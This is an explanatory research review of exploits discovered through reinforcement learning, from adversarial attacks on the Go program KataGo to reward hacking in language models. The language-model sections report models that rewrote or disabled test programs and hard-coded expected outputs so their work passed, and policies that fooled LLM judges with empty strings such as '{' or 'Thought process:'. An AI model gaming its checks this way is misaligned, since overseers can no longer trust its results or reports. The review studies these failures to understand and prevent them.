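In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones of the same colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the whole group. Players may also pass, and the game ends when both pass in a row. Each player then scores their own stones plus any empty areas that only their stones surround.

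The first attacker claimed one corner and left scattered stones in the large area KataGo controlled. Human players would normally agree that such stones were lost and remove them before counting. But under the rules KataGo was using, the stones stay on the board, and KataGo gets no points for the empty space around them.

KataGo's network passed anyway, the attacker passed too, and the game ended with KataGo behind. This happened in 247 of 250 games. After its last move in these games, KataGo predicted on average that it would win by 134 points, when it was about to lose by 86.

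Without search, KataGo lost 99.9% of games to this attacker, which was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attack stopped working when KataGo used as few as 32 visits of search. Wang and colleagues had turned off KataGo's optional settings for human-style play, and KataGo had trained under almost the same rules as those used in these games. This counts against some observers' suspicion that it was only following human etiquette.

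An untrained policy was already close to this exploit. The researchers also wrote a simple program that places stones at random and passes whenever KataGo has passed and ending the game would give the program the win. The version of KataGo at the start of the attacker's curriculum, playing without search, lost every game to this program. A new attacker ordinarily scatters stones all over the board, which produces positions very unlike those in KataGo's training games. The attacker could probably find its first wins by luck and then improve on them.

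### Capturing a ring

Wang and colleagues changed KataGo's code so that it could not pass while doing so might still cost it the game. The passing attacker then lost all 1,000 of its test games. They trained a new attacker against the altered program, and it found a different strategy, the *cyclic attack*:

1. The attacker builds a small group in one quarter of the board that appears to be doomed.
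2. KataGo surrounds that group, and the surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. Over the next hundred moves or so, the attacker gradually surrounds the ring from the outside while KataGo plays elsewhere.
4. The attacker fills the ring's last liberties and captures all of it, which usually decides the game.

In a game that an expert on the team analysed, the attacker began the small group on move 20 and started to encircle the ring on move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring with a move that a player with a few months' experience might have found. KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of such a game, and often doesn't lower that estimate until one move before the capture.

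KataGo's developer, David Wu (username lightvector), offers a simplified explanation in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*. The network may have learned to judge whether a group is safe by something like following it in every direction and adding up the liberties until it reaches the ends. A ring has no ends, so this process counts the same liberties repeatedly, and the ring seems very safe even when it has hardly any liberties left.

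Some evidence supports the idea that the ring shape is the problem. Wang and colleagues broke the ring in several positions by changing one or two stones, without affecting which groups were safe or what the best move was. KataGo's evaluation often changed sharply, and a few parts of one late layer of its network reacted strongly. These results don't show that the network literally counts liberties twice.

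Against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games. Training the attacker took 14% as much computing power as training KataGo, and an earlier version trained with 7.6% already won 94% of its games against the altered program. KataGo improved only slowly with more search. With 10 million visits per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, it still lost 36 of 50 games. The researchers also picked five positions from lost games where KataGo could still have won, and it chose a losing move in all five, even with a billion visits.

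Games from different points in training show how the attacker's strategy developed. At first it consistently beat only an early version of KataGo, capturing groups in no clear pattern. About 40% of the way through, it was luring KataGo into building large groups with few liberties, though only some of these groups were rings. Halfway through, it was mostly using rings, but these traps failed when KataGo used search. Near the end of training, it learned to set up rings that were already lost several moves before the capture, which makes them harder to detect by search.

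### Other programs and human players

The attacker had trained only against KataGo and kept predicting its opponent's moves with KataGo's network, even when playing other programs. It still won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. Those are low rates, but even the best humans almost never beat either program at the settings used.

Humans can use the attack more successfully. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on an online Go server, an independently run version of KataGo. Pelrine also beat it after giving it nine free stones at the start. By contrast, Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) reports that organisers gave the world's strongest professional two stones and extra time to make a 2026 match against KataGo roughly even.

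The attack has worked against at least five other Go programs, including the closed-source Golaxy and FineArt, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. Human players transferred it easily, so it can't depend on an exact sequence of moves. It is a strategy that people can understand and adapt, unlike the contorted posture that made the simulated runner fall over.

The attacker is a poor player. It lost to a team member who was a Go novice, and it ranked at about beginner level over more than 2,300 games on the online server. Yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. This is good evidence that the attacker had found a specific weakness in KataGo, since a generally stronger program would also have beaten the novice.

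### Attempts at a defence

When Gleave and colleagues gave the runner extra training against its attacker, the attacker's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. They then trained a new attacker against the improved runner, and this attacker won at least as often as the original. It used a different method, tripping the runner by lying in its way, which suggests that the extra training had at least made the runner harder to confuse.

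KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with rings. Within months, the original attacker hardly ever won. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo, and its win rate with 4,096 visits recovered to 47%.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. They attacked later versions of KataGo that had practised on ring positions for longer. They also ran nine rounds in which KataGo learned to beat the latest attacker and the attacker then learned to beat the new KataGo. Finally, they replaced KataGo's type of network. New attackers beat all three defences:

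| Victim | Attack | Victim's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| New type of network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. FAR.AI's *Beyond the Board* reports that the ring attack on the December 2023 version won only 27% of games when KataGo used 65,536 visits. After the nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier attackers. A new attacker, which had used less than 5% as much computing power as KataGo, then won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

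In the "gift" attack, which doesn't involve rings, KataGo gives up two stones for no good reason. It apparently predicts that it can capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. KataGo's developer notes in the comments on *Beyond the Board* that this rule makes no difference in over 99.9% of positions. When the developer switched to another version of the rule, the network's predictions for the gift positions didn't change, so the network seems never to have learned that the rule matters there.

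Tseng and colleagues used the new type of network to test one possible cause. KataGo and the other vulnerable programs use convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board and might therefore be bad at recognising a large ring. A vision transformer can relate distant points directly. The researchers trained one entirely through self-play until it played at about the level of top humans, and ring attacks beat it too. The original attacker, with no further training, won 2.5% of games against it. Tseng and colleagues report that a network combining both designs, from *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), is more robust but still vulnerable. They suspect self-play is the common cause, because an agent that only plays copies of itself has little incentive to explore unusual positions.

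### An adversarial search made of ordinary parts

None of these experiments can refute the strong form of the assumption, that only adversarial search finds off-manifold exploits, because the researchers designed the training to make the victims fail. They chose the victims and froze them, ordered KataGo's versions by difficulty, and blocked the passing trick to see what other exploits would emerge.

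But the reward and the learning algorithm were nothing special. Freezing the victim turns a two-player game into an ordinary problem with one agent. If $b$ is the victim's action and $\pi_v$ its frozen policy, the probability that the attacker's action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

$$T_{\text{attacker}}(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_b \pi_v(b \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a, b),$$

where $T$ describes the rules or physics of the game. The victim's mistakes thereby become part of the environment, like the movement rule that allowed box surfing in hide-and-seek. Training reinforces whatever wins in that environment, and the experimenters' motives appear nowhere in the formula.

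This works because one player's win is the other's loss, so a reward for winning is also a reward for making the opponent fail. In cooperative games, these rewards differ. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes a game in which partners collect coins. An attacker rewarded for its partner's failure collected none, and every partner scored zero, which revealed nothing about the partners' weaknesses. Finding those weaknesses required a modified method that prevents the attacker from sabotaging the game.

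An agent rewarded for beating a frozen copy of KataGo might learn to capture ring-shaped groups of stones even if its developers only wanted a strong Go player and weren't looking for a flaw. It might instead learn to play better Go, particularly if it started out as a competent player. Wang and colleagues chose random starting weights partly to make that outcome less likely.

The starting policy also seems to affect which weakness an attacker finds. When Wang and colleagues started one from an early KataGo network, it exploited a flaw in their own patch against passing. It set up positions where any move except a pass loses stones. Tseng and colleagues found the gift attack by starting from an early version of the attacker that had not yet learned to use rings. KataGo's developer thinks that each attacker settles somewhat arbitrarily on one or two of the many flaws and has no incentive to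 find more.

The robot experiment is cleaner evidence about on-policy reinforcement learning than the Go experiment. Its attackers used a standard on-policy algorithm and learned about their victims only by playing against them. The Go attackers also used the victim's network to plan each move, and they learned by imitating a search, with some reuse of recent games. The Go experiment mainly adds that a superhuman victim can still have this kind of weakness.

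### What self-play missed

KataGo was itself trained by ordinary reinforcement learning to win at Go. It had played about 56.6 million games by the time of the attack, while the attacker needed about 1 million to learn the ring strategy. The simulated robots had also trained for 34 to 68 times as long as their attackers. If ordinary training easily found exploits like these, KataGo should have started capturing its own rings and then learned to protect them.

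This is evidence for the weak form of the assumption, that ordinary training finds off-manifold exploits too rarely to matter. Other searches missed the strategy too. Go players had been using KataGo since 2019, and Wu had found in tests that two other programs often misjudged rings, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had turned this weakness into a way of winning.

Three things probably kept self-play from finding the exploit. First, large rings are rare in normal games. Wu estimates that the faulty way of counting works on more than 99.9% of the positions that come up, so training did little to push the network towards a better one. Second, a copy of KataGo would also misjudge its opponent's ring as safe, so it would assign little value to attacking the ring. Third, the strategy requires many bad moves that leave the attacker far behind before the capture, and the attacker loses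 if the opponent spots the danger. Any small step towards the exploit would usually have lowered KataGo's chances against itself.

The first defence suggests that KataGo was vulnerable mainly because self-play seldom reached the relevant positions. Once a tiny share of self-play games started from rings, KataGo learned to handle the original attack within months, using its usual algorithm. It did not learn to handle every variation, so lack of exposure is only part of the explanation.

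Self-play may also have found and repaired many other exploits. An attacker can find only the weaknesses left in the finished program, so these experiments are a biased sample of what self-play can discover. Results against KataGo hint at such repairs. The program that plays random stones won every game against the early version but was much less successful against the strongest version, with neither version using search. Another simple program, which plays random moves near the edge of the board, also beat the early version every time but won at most 45% of its games against the strongest one. Ordinary training had evidently removed much of the weakness, but we can't tell from these figures whether KataGo ever exploited it against itself first.

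KataGo's record is therefore strong evidence that self-play can miss an exploit that needs a long, disadvantageous build-up. It is much weaker evidence about faults an agent can reach through small improvements, such as box surfing, or about agents trained against something other than copies of themselves.

### What a frozen victim changes

In self-play, the losing side also learns from each game it loses to a trick, which can stop an exploit before it becomes common. Suppose again that a trick starts out in one in a million games and becomes 1.1 times as likely with each success. Against a frozen victim, the trick can grow to more than 10% of games. If the victim learns to counter it after 50 successes, it peaks at about one game in 8,500, so someone watching the training would probably never notice it.

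The Go experiments suggest that learning to counter a known attack takes relatively little computing power. Over the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues used 18 times as much computing power to train attackers as to train KataGo to resist them. KataGo usually learned to beat the latest attacker in more than 95% of games. If KataGo had kept learning while the attacker trained, the attacker would have had to find new variations constantly, but because KataGo was frozen, the attacker could use its whole training run to refine the same attack.

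Attackers also specialise in the exact network they train against. When Wang and colleagues retrained their attacker to beat the improved KataGo, its win rate against the old version fell from 97% to 56%. The passing attacker similarly got worse against an early version of KataGo as it got better against the latest one. A network that changed every few hours might therefore be much harder to exploit reliably, even if each version had just as many flaws.

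Methods other than reinforcement learning can also find weaknesses in a fixed target agent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which, without any training, searches directly for game situations that a given agent handles badly.

Gleave and colleagues point out that developers of safety-critical systems normally test a model and then freeze it, because further training could introduce new problems. Further training caused such a problem in their own defence, where the runner trained only against its attacker became much better at beating it but lost its ability to play against an ordinary blocker.

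## Which exploits does reinforcement learning find in language models?

A language model usually gets its reward from something that stays fixed throughout training, such as a reward model, a second language model acting as a judge, or a program that runs tests. An exploit can therefore keep earning reward for the whole run, as the ring attack did against a frozen KataGo.

Training has so far found three kinds of exploits. Some are readable, so a person who sees the answer can tell how it earned the reward. Others are degenerate strings, such as a lone "{", that contain no answer but fool a judge. The rarest kind is gibberish, long runs of random characters, which is the closest counterpart to the contorted posture that made the simulated runner fall over.

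### Exploits that a person can read

Length and flattery are two familiar readable exploits. People who compare answers tend to prefer longer and more agreeable ones, and a reward model trained on their choices can learn to reward those qualities even when they don't improve the answer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes the general problem, in which the gap between the score and the true objective widens as a policy optimises a learned reward model harder. But the size of the gap doesn't show which behaviours cause it, and exploits based on length or flattery are hard to count because a longer or friendlier answer is sometimes better.

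Tampering with tests is much easier to count. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measures it in a small environment based on the number game Countdown, where the model must combine a few numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. The model can edit two files, one containing the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and the other containing the test program. It gets a point whenever the test program reports success, plus a small reward for correct formatting. The researchers separately check the answer against the original problem, so they know when a model has passed the test without solving the problem.

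Researchers trained eight open-weight models, none larger than 8 billion parameters, directly in this environment. Two learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the game. One of the two, a 3-billion-parameter model, ended up cheating on about 60% of problems by changing the target to a number it could reach. The researchers had deliberately left the files editable, but they added no reward specifically for looking for a loophole.

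Khalifa and colleagues point to published accounts of similar tampering in commercial training, where OpenAI and Anthropic models learned to override test programs in the companies' own coding environments. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) cites an August 2026 post by Anthropic for reports that loopholes had begun to appear faster than people could filter or fix them. Readable exploits are by far the best documented of the three kinds.

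Dharna and colleagues argue that training on internet data has not fixed the failures of earlier agents and can make them worse. Test tampering fits this view, because a random policy would have to discover by chance that rewriting a test works, whereas a language model trained on a great deal of code has already learned what a test file does.

### Empty answers that fool a judge

Degenerate strings first came to wide attention through a failed training run, described in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The run used REINFORCE to train a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions. A 72-billion-parameter judge model received the question, a reference answer and the response, and output YES or NO. During the run, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

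The researchers then gave the trained model 5,000 new questions. It answered 94% of them with only the words "Thought Process:" and the rest with similar openers, such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of these empty answers as correct.

Nobody was looking for a flaw when the run collapsed, and the collapse prompted the paper. The behaviour was far from what the designers expected but probably close to the starting policy. Language models often begin a worked answer with an opener like this, so the model only had to stop early. The training set had 30,000 questions with four responses to each, so one pass through it produces 120,000 responses, which is tiny compared with the hide-and-seek run.

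Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges accept empty answers because they sometimes solve the problem themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution, ignoring the response. To test this, they removed the question from the judge's instructions. On grade-school maths problems, the large judge's average acceptance rate for ten empty answers fell from 88% to zero. On general reasoning questions it fell only from 62% to 50%, so this can't be the whole explanation.

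Stronger judges of the time had the same weakness. GPT-4o accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." as a correct answer to 54% of the grade-school problems, and Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a single blank space for 58% of the problems in a harder set. These figures come from an adversarial search in which the researchers chose the strings themselves, so they show which flaws exist but not which ones training would find.

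In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a 7-billion-parameter model being trained on maths problems found an even shorter answer. A rule-based program checked each answer first, and a small judge model rechecked the ones it rejected. The researchers had fine-tuned the judge for this job, which made it more accurate.

After about 450 training steps the reward rose sharply, but GPT-4o's independent grades of the policy's answers did not rise with it and later fell steeply. The policy had started to answer with single characters such as "{". In one example from Huang and colleagues, the correct answer is 0.3. The judge had been given this answer as a reference and in effect used it to fill in the response. Its written reasoning treats "{" as the set {0.3}, then concludes that a set with one element is equivalent to that element.

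### True gibberish

The same policy also learned to answer with long strings of random letters, digits and punctuation. In the printed example, the judge copies the gibberish, stops reasoning mid-sentence and marks the two answers as equivalent. A person could not tell from reading the string why it works.

Ordinary training can find a bizarre exploit in a language model, but the documentation is limited. Huang and colleagues saw the reward diverge from GPT-4o's grading on two other sets of problems, but they used the same judge each time. They don't give separate counts for single characters and gibberish, or trace how the policy came to write random characters.

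The string also didn't have to be very special. When the researchers tested the judge separately with random strings of 1,000 characters, it accepted 10.6% of them. The hard part for the policy was presumably starting to write nonsense, because once it did, it would have been rewarded about one time in ten without searching for particular characters.

Two features of the run may have helped. The policy produced 8,192 responses per step, or about 3.7 million by step 450, some 30 times as many as in one pass through Zhao and colleagues' data. The researchers had also turned off the KL penalty, which is commonly used to discourage outputs that the starting policy would be unlikely to produce.

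The team also trained a policy against the original judge, before fine-tuning. The policy never exploited it, even though the original judge accepted random gibberish on 20.8% of problems, about twice the rate after fine-tuning, and single symbols on 23.6%, compared with 29.5% after fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues guessed that their policy wasn't strong enough to do so. In any case, a list of the judge's mistakes had not been enough to predict which exploits training would find.

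### Predicting which exploit comes first

In November 2026, Lyu and colleagues offered a better predictor. For each of their 14 patterns, they calculated the *exposure* before training:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times \text{FPR},$$

where $N$ is the number of responses per training step, $\hat{p}$ is how often the starting policy produces the pattern, and FPR (the false-positive rate) is how often the judge accepts it. The result is the expected number of rewarded exploits per step.

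In one run, the starting policy answered "{" 2.46% of the time, and the judge accepted it on 69% of problems. The policy answered "Thought process:" only 0.66% of the time, but the judge accepted that on 86%. With 256 responses per step, the exposure, or expected number of accepted responses per step, was 4.3 for "{" and 1.5 for "Thought process:". The policy was therefore expected to exploit "{" first, even though the judge accepted "Thought process:" at a higher rate, and it did.

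The small policy hardly ever produced such patterns by itself, so the researchers planted them in its fine-tuning data, replacing some of the 2,000 correct answers the policy had written. They split the patterns into three groups and planted them at different rates, so that each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. With equal rates, differences in exposure would have come almost entirely from the judge. They then rotated the rates among the groups to make three starting policies, so that a given pattern was common in one policy and rare in another, while the judge's tendency to accept it stayed the same.

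The main experiment used seven judges and 36 runs of 300 steps each. The researchers said exploitation had begun when a pattern's share of wrong but accepted answers had risen by at least 5 percentage points at two checks in a row. This happened in 12 runs. In all 12, the first pattern to meet this criterion was the one with the highest exposure.

| Predictor | Main runs (12 with exploitation) | Runs with two planted patterns (6) | Runs with one pattern blocked (4) |
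|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Judge's error rate alone | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Starting frequency alone | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The table shows how many times each predictor correctly predicted the first exploit. An obvious objection to the main experiment is that junk made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. In the six runs with two planted patterns, it made up at most 3.8%. For the last column, Lyu and colleagues repeated earlier runs with a rule that rejected one pattern, to simulate a patched judge. They chose both sets of runs so that exposure would give a different prediction from at least one of the simpler predictors, which partly explains why those predictors did badly. But they recorded every prediction before training, so exposure could also have failed.

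Exposure also explains the puzzle about the two versions of the judge. In this newer audit, the fine-tuned version accepted "{" on 63% of problems, while the original accepted it on only 13%. When the same three starting policies were trained on hard problems, they exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one. That was the only run in which any pattern had high exposure under the original judge.

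High exposure also seems to be necessary. In the main runs, no pattern took off with an exposure below 1.92. The researchers found this cutoff in runs with four of the judges, and it correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur in eight of nine runs with the other three.

Some newer judges are still vulnerable. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted "{" on 85% of problems but almost nothing else on the list. Another 2026 model, Qwen3.8-27B, accepted only "Thought process:" and "True", each on less than 2% of problems.

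Exposure predicts only the first exploit, and a different one may dominate by the end. In the run described above, "{" became much more frequent at step 40 and "Thought process:" at step 50, and by step 300 the second had replaced the first. Once nearly every answer is "{", the average response succeeds about 69% of the time. A string that succeeds 86% of the time then has an advantage over the average, provided the policy still produces it occasionally.

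### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

Before training, Lyu and colleagues had the policy try every problem eight times. They called a problem hard if it succeeded once or twice and easy if it succeeded five to seven times. They then ran 12 pairs of training runs, where the two runs in each pair differed only in whether they used hard or easy problems. The policy exploited the judge on the hard problems in seven pairs and never did so on the easy ones.

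The explanation lies in the training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which is widely used for language models. GRPO has no critic. The policy answers each question several times, and the algorithm compares each reward with the average for that question, then divides by the standard deviation. If the policy gives eight answers and the judge accepts a share $q$ of them, each accepted answer gets an advantage of

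$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

An accepted answer gets an advantage of about 2.5 if it is the only one of eight that the judge accepts, but only about 0.5 if the judge accepts six. At the start of training, the easily fooled judges accepted around 20% of responses to hard problems and 61 to 67% of responses to easy ones, so an accepted exploit had about 2.6 times as much influence on the policy when the problem was hard.

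A model also gains from submitting junk only when junk succeeds more often than a real attempt. The fine-tuned judge accepts "{" 63% of the time, but an ordinary attempt at an easy problem succeeds about two times in three, so the model gains nothing by switching. On a hard problem, "{" succeeds roughly three times as often as a real attempt.

The hard and easy problems came from different mixtures of two sources, which complicates the comparison. The gap in advantage remained within a single source, but the researchers did not train policies on a single source to check whether the gap in exploitation also remained.

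### How long would it take without planting?

These figures allow a rough estimate of when the small policy would have found an exploit by itself. With 256 responses per step, its original rate of 19 junk answers in 174,760 responses comes to

$$256 \times \frac{19}{174{,}760} \approx 0.028$$

junk answers per step, or one every 36 steps. In the main runs, a pattern took off only after the policy had collected between 234 and 804 rewards for it. At a constant rate of 0.028 per step, it would take about 8,400 steps to collect 234 rewards and about 29,000 to collect 804. The actual runs lasted 300 steps, so it is no surprise that the three control runs without planted patterns found nothing.

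The estimate of 8,400 steps assumes that the judge accepts every junk answer and that all 14 patterns count towards the same total. Both assumptions lower the estimate. It may still be too high, because it also assumes a constant rate, whereas rewarded patterns become more common. The planted patterns that took off in the main runs earned rewards at 1.2 to 2.6 times their initial rate. But a pattern that appears once in 36 steps could just as easily fade between appearances.

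The estimate depends heavily on the size of the run. At 8,192 responses per step, the number Huang and colleagues used, the same policy would produce nearly one junk answer per step and about 400 by step 450, which is when their own policy began to exploit its judge. The match may be a coincidence, since their policy was a larger model that may have produced junk at a different rate. GRPO also averages its updates over the batch, so one rewarded answer among 8,192 moves the weights less than one among 256. Still, a large run can produce an exploit every few minutes that a small experiment would almost never sample.

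The unplanted runs support the weak form of the assumption, that ordinary training finds these exploits too rarely to matter, but only for one policy with 1.5 billion parameters, 14 known patterns and a short run on a single graphics card. A larger policy may also find patterns that are not on the list.

### A little cheating in the training data

Cheating can also get into fine-tuning data by accident. Khalifa and colleagues asked OpenAI's o4-mini for about 16,000 worked solutions to their number game, which they planned to use as examples for smaller models. When o4-mini couldn't find a solution, it occasionally cheated, for example by rewriting the test so that it always passed. The researchers then applied a common filter that kept every solution that passed the tests, including those that cheated. Cheating solutions made up about 1.2% of the remaining 15,599 examples, or fewer than 200.

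Models fine-tuned on these examples almost never cheated before reinforcement learning. During it, a 7-billion-parameter model that had not cheated when trained without the examples began to cheat within 100 steps and ended up cheating on 96% of problems. When the researchers repeated the training without the cheating examples, the model hardly ever cheated and solved about 78% of the problems properly. The examples therefore caused the cheating, at least in this model.

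About 1% was enough to make most of the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters cheat, but Llama 3.1 8B and most smaller models did not cheat. To test whether the smaller models needed more examples, the researchers kept the dataset at 2,000 examples and varied the share that showed cheating. At 5%, one small model cheated about 80% of the time by the end of training, while another levelled off at 19%. Higher shares generally led to earlier and more frequent cheating.

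A rewritten test always passes, so the false-positive rate is effectively 1 and exposure depends only on how often the model rewrites tests. Fine-tuning raised that frequency from almost zero to a level that training could amplify.

Fine-tuning also affected which exploit the model used. The model fine-tuned on o4-mini's cheating nearly always disabled the check in the test file, while the one that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone changed the target number and left the test file untouched. Both exploits are easy for a person to recognise.

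The habit also spread to other tasks. Among the 7-billion-parameter model's solutions that passed the visible tests on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, the share that cheated rose from 3% before any training to 38% afterwards. Most of this cheating must have been new to the model, because it consisted of writing the expected outputs directly into the code. Another language model classified the solutions, and its agreement with human reviewers ranged from moderate to substantial, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

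### When does cheating take over?

Deng and colleagues studied timing on a much larger scale, with 325 training runs on programming problems. They planted two loopholes, both visible in the prompt. In the first, the instructions mention a function that will test the solution but don't show its code, so the model can write its own, too lenient version. In the second, a solution gets full reward if it passes the few examples printed in the problem, so the model can return the answers to those examples. The models were small, with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters.

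The researchers defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of all responses exploited the loophole. They found that the initial rate of hacking did not determine the onset, since a policy that hacked more often at the start could take considerably longer to reach 50% than one that hacked less. With the same starting policy, the onset also changed with the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of responses per problem. It came earlier with more responses per problem, presumably because rare hacks then turned up sooner.

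The simulator SimHack predicts the onset of hacking without training the model. For each problem, it stores the probabilities that a response will be correct, a hack or something else. At each simulated step, it draws responses from these probabilities, then adjusts them for all the problems, including those not in the current batch, because a hack that earns a reward on one problem makes hacking more likely on others. It estimates the size of the adjustments from a few real runs.

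After fitting SimHack to ten runs of the smaller model, the researchers used it to predict the larger model's onset under eight training set-ups. Its typical error was 11.3%. Predictions based on five real runs of the same set-up were off by 23.5%, which shows how much the onset varies by chance. Both methods had zero error on one set-up, probably because hacking rarely took over there and the researchers recorded the last step as the onset for runs where it never did. Without that set-up, the errors rise to about 13% and 27%.

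They then used the simulator to choose among orderings of the same problems. In real training, the four orderings chosen this way delayed the onset of hacking by an average of 97% compared with four ordinary ones. Starting with the easy problems tended to make hacking start earlier. Deng and colleagues suggest this is because the hard problems are then grouped together later in training, when correct answers are too rare to compete with hacks. This explanation fits the finding that policies exploited judges only on hard problems.

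The two groups' apparent disagreement about how much the starting policy reveals can be explained by what they compared. Lyu and colleagues predicted which of several exploits would come first within a run. All the exploits in a run share the same learning rate and problems, so the effects of these on the order largely cancel out. If one exploit earns four rewards per step and another earns one, halving the learning rate should delay both without changing their order. Deng and colleagues compared the timing of a single exploit across runs, where differences in learning rate and problems don't cancel out.

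The quantities also differ. Both groups found that frequency alone is not enough. Exposure includes the judge's error rate, and the starting frequency alone correctly identified the first exploit in only two of the 12 main runs. The two groups also chose very different milestones. A rise of 5 percentage points comes early, when the initial supply of rewards still matters a lot. By the time half of all responses are hacks, the result also depends on how quickly hacking spreads between problems and how well honest answers compete with it.

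The junk-answer experiments are some evidence that the timing of exploitation is harder to predict than which pattern will be exploited. Lyu and colleagues used their main runs to estimate when exploitation would begin in the six runs with only two planted patterns. Exposure correctly predicted the pattern in all six, but exploitation began early, at 62 to 73% of the predicted step. Only the mixture of examples in the fine-tuning data had changed; the judges, the learning rate and the pool of problems were the same.

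## Why do control and game agents reach stranger exploits than language models do?

Whether control and game agents reach stranger exploits than language models depends on how we judge strangeness. If we judge it by what the designers expected, the two kinds of system look similar. Zhao and colleagues did not expect a model to answer questions with only the words "Thought process:", and the hide-and-seek team did not expect seekers to surf on boxes.

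Control and game agents reach stranger exploits than language models do when strangeness is measured against the starting policy. An untrained seeker would almost never bring a box to a ramp, climb onto it and ride it to a fort. Before reinforcement learning, a language model already often begins answers with an opening phrase and can edit a test file. Most of its exploits also look like text from its training data. The main exception is the long strings of random characters that fooled Huang and colleagues' judge.

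Control agents have also found exploits close to their starting policy, such as walking out of the StarCraft battle. Their exploits therefore range from near that policy to far from it, while language models have mostly found near ones.

Part of this gap comes from where training starts. A robot that begins with random twitching has to change its behavior a great deal whether it learns to walk properly or finds an exploit, while a language model can often answer correctly before reinforcement learning begins. Reporting may also widen the gap. A team whose language model starts writing random characters will probably treat the run as broken and restart it, whereas a team whose simulated cheetah learns to cartwheel has a good video to share.

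### Starting from fluent text

Training mostly reinforces what the policy already produces, and a language model produces fluent text. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) illustrates this limit with a small policy that picks from a fixed table of actions. The reward depended on each action's hidden quality. The actions also had a second trait that was correlated with quality but didn't affect the reward. Under GRPO, the trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative. If no action displayed the trait, its frequency could not change. The same is nearly true of gibberish in a language model that never writes it, although shared weights in a real network can still shift its probability slightly.

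A pretrained model also has easy exploits close to its usual behavior, and these can keep it from reaching more distant ones. For example, rewriting a test program works every time. Once a model does this on every problem, all the answers in a GRPO group get the same reward, so none is better than average and the updates stop.

A policy can settle on the weaker of two exploits if it stops producing the stronger one. In one run, Lyu and colleagues planted two patterns in the fine-tuning data. The judge accepted the first on 61% of problems and the second on 90%, but the policy produced the first more often, so the first came to dominate its answers. By then the second had disappeared, and it never reappeared. In three similar runs, the policy still produced the second pattern occasionally, and the second replaced the first.

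*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves that how often a model makes the right choice early in training can also determine whether it learns a legitimate skill. In the paper's simplest example, reinforcement learning succeeds if the base model picks the right subtask often enough at the start. Otherwise, training can settle on a poor solution, because flawed reasoning sometimes reaches the right answer and earns a reward.

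Robots don't have to start from random behaviour, however. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder expects robotics to follow language models, with large-scale imitation first and reinforcement learning in simulation afterwards. If fluent starting behaviour keeps exploits ordinary, robots trained this way should find fewer bizarre ones. The early evidence is mixed. Jiang and colleagues trained a policy in a video model after starting it from demonstrations, yet its success in the model still exceeded its success on the benchmark.

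### Does training leave the base model's range?

A language model gives every string some probability, so strictly speaking no string is outside its range. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, instead count a question as within a model's reach if at least one of many attempts, usually thousands, is correct. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. One of the trained models, ProRL, has 1.5 billion parameters and went through an unusually long training run designed to keep it exploring.

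| Task | Attempts per question | Solved by the base model | Solved by ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard graph colouring | 1 | 12% | 96% |
| Hard graph colouring | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Counting legs | 1 | 4% | 28% |
| Counting legs | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |

Training made ProRL far more reliable on a single attempt, but with enough attempts the base model matched or overtook it. Across all 3,404 questions, the second version of ProRL solved 48 that the base model never solved, and failed on 175 that the base model solved. When success is rare, some questions will switch between solved and unsolved by luck, but luck alone should produce about as many gains as losses.

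Learning from one's own samples seems to be part of the cause. Wu and colleagues trained two copies of the same base model on the same problems, one to imitate worked solutions and the other by reinforcement learning. Imitation kept or increased the number of questions the model could solve on all six maths benchmarks, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four.

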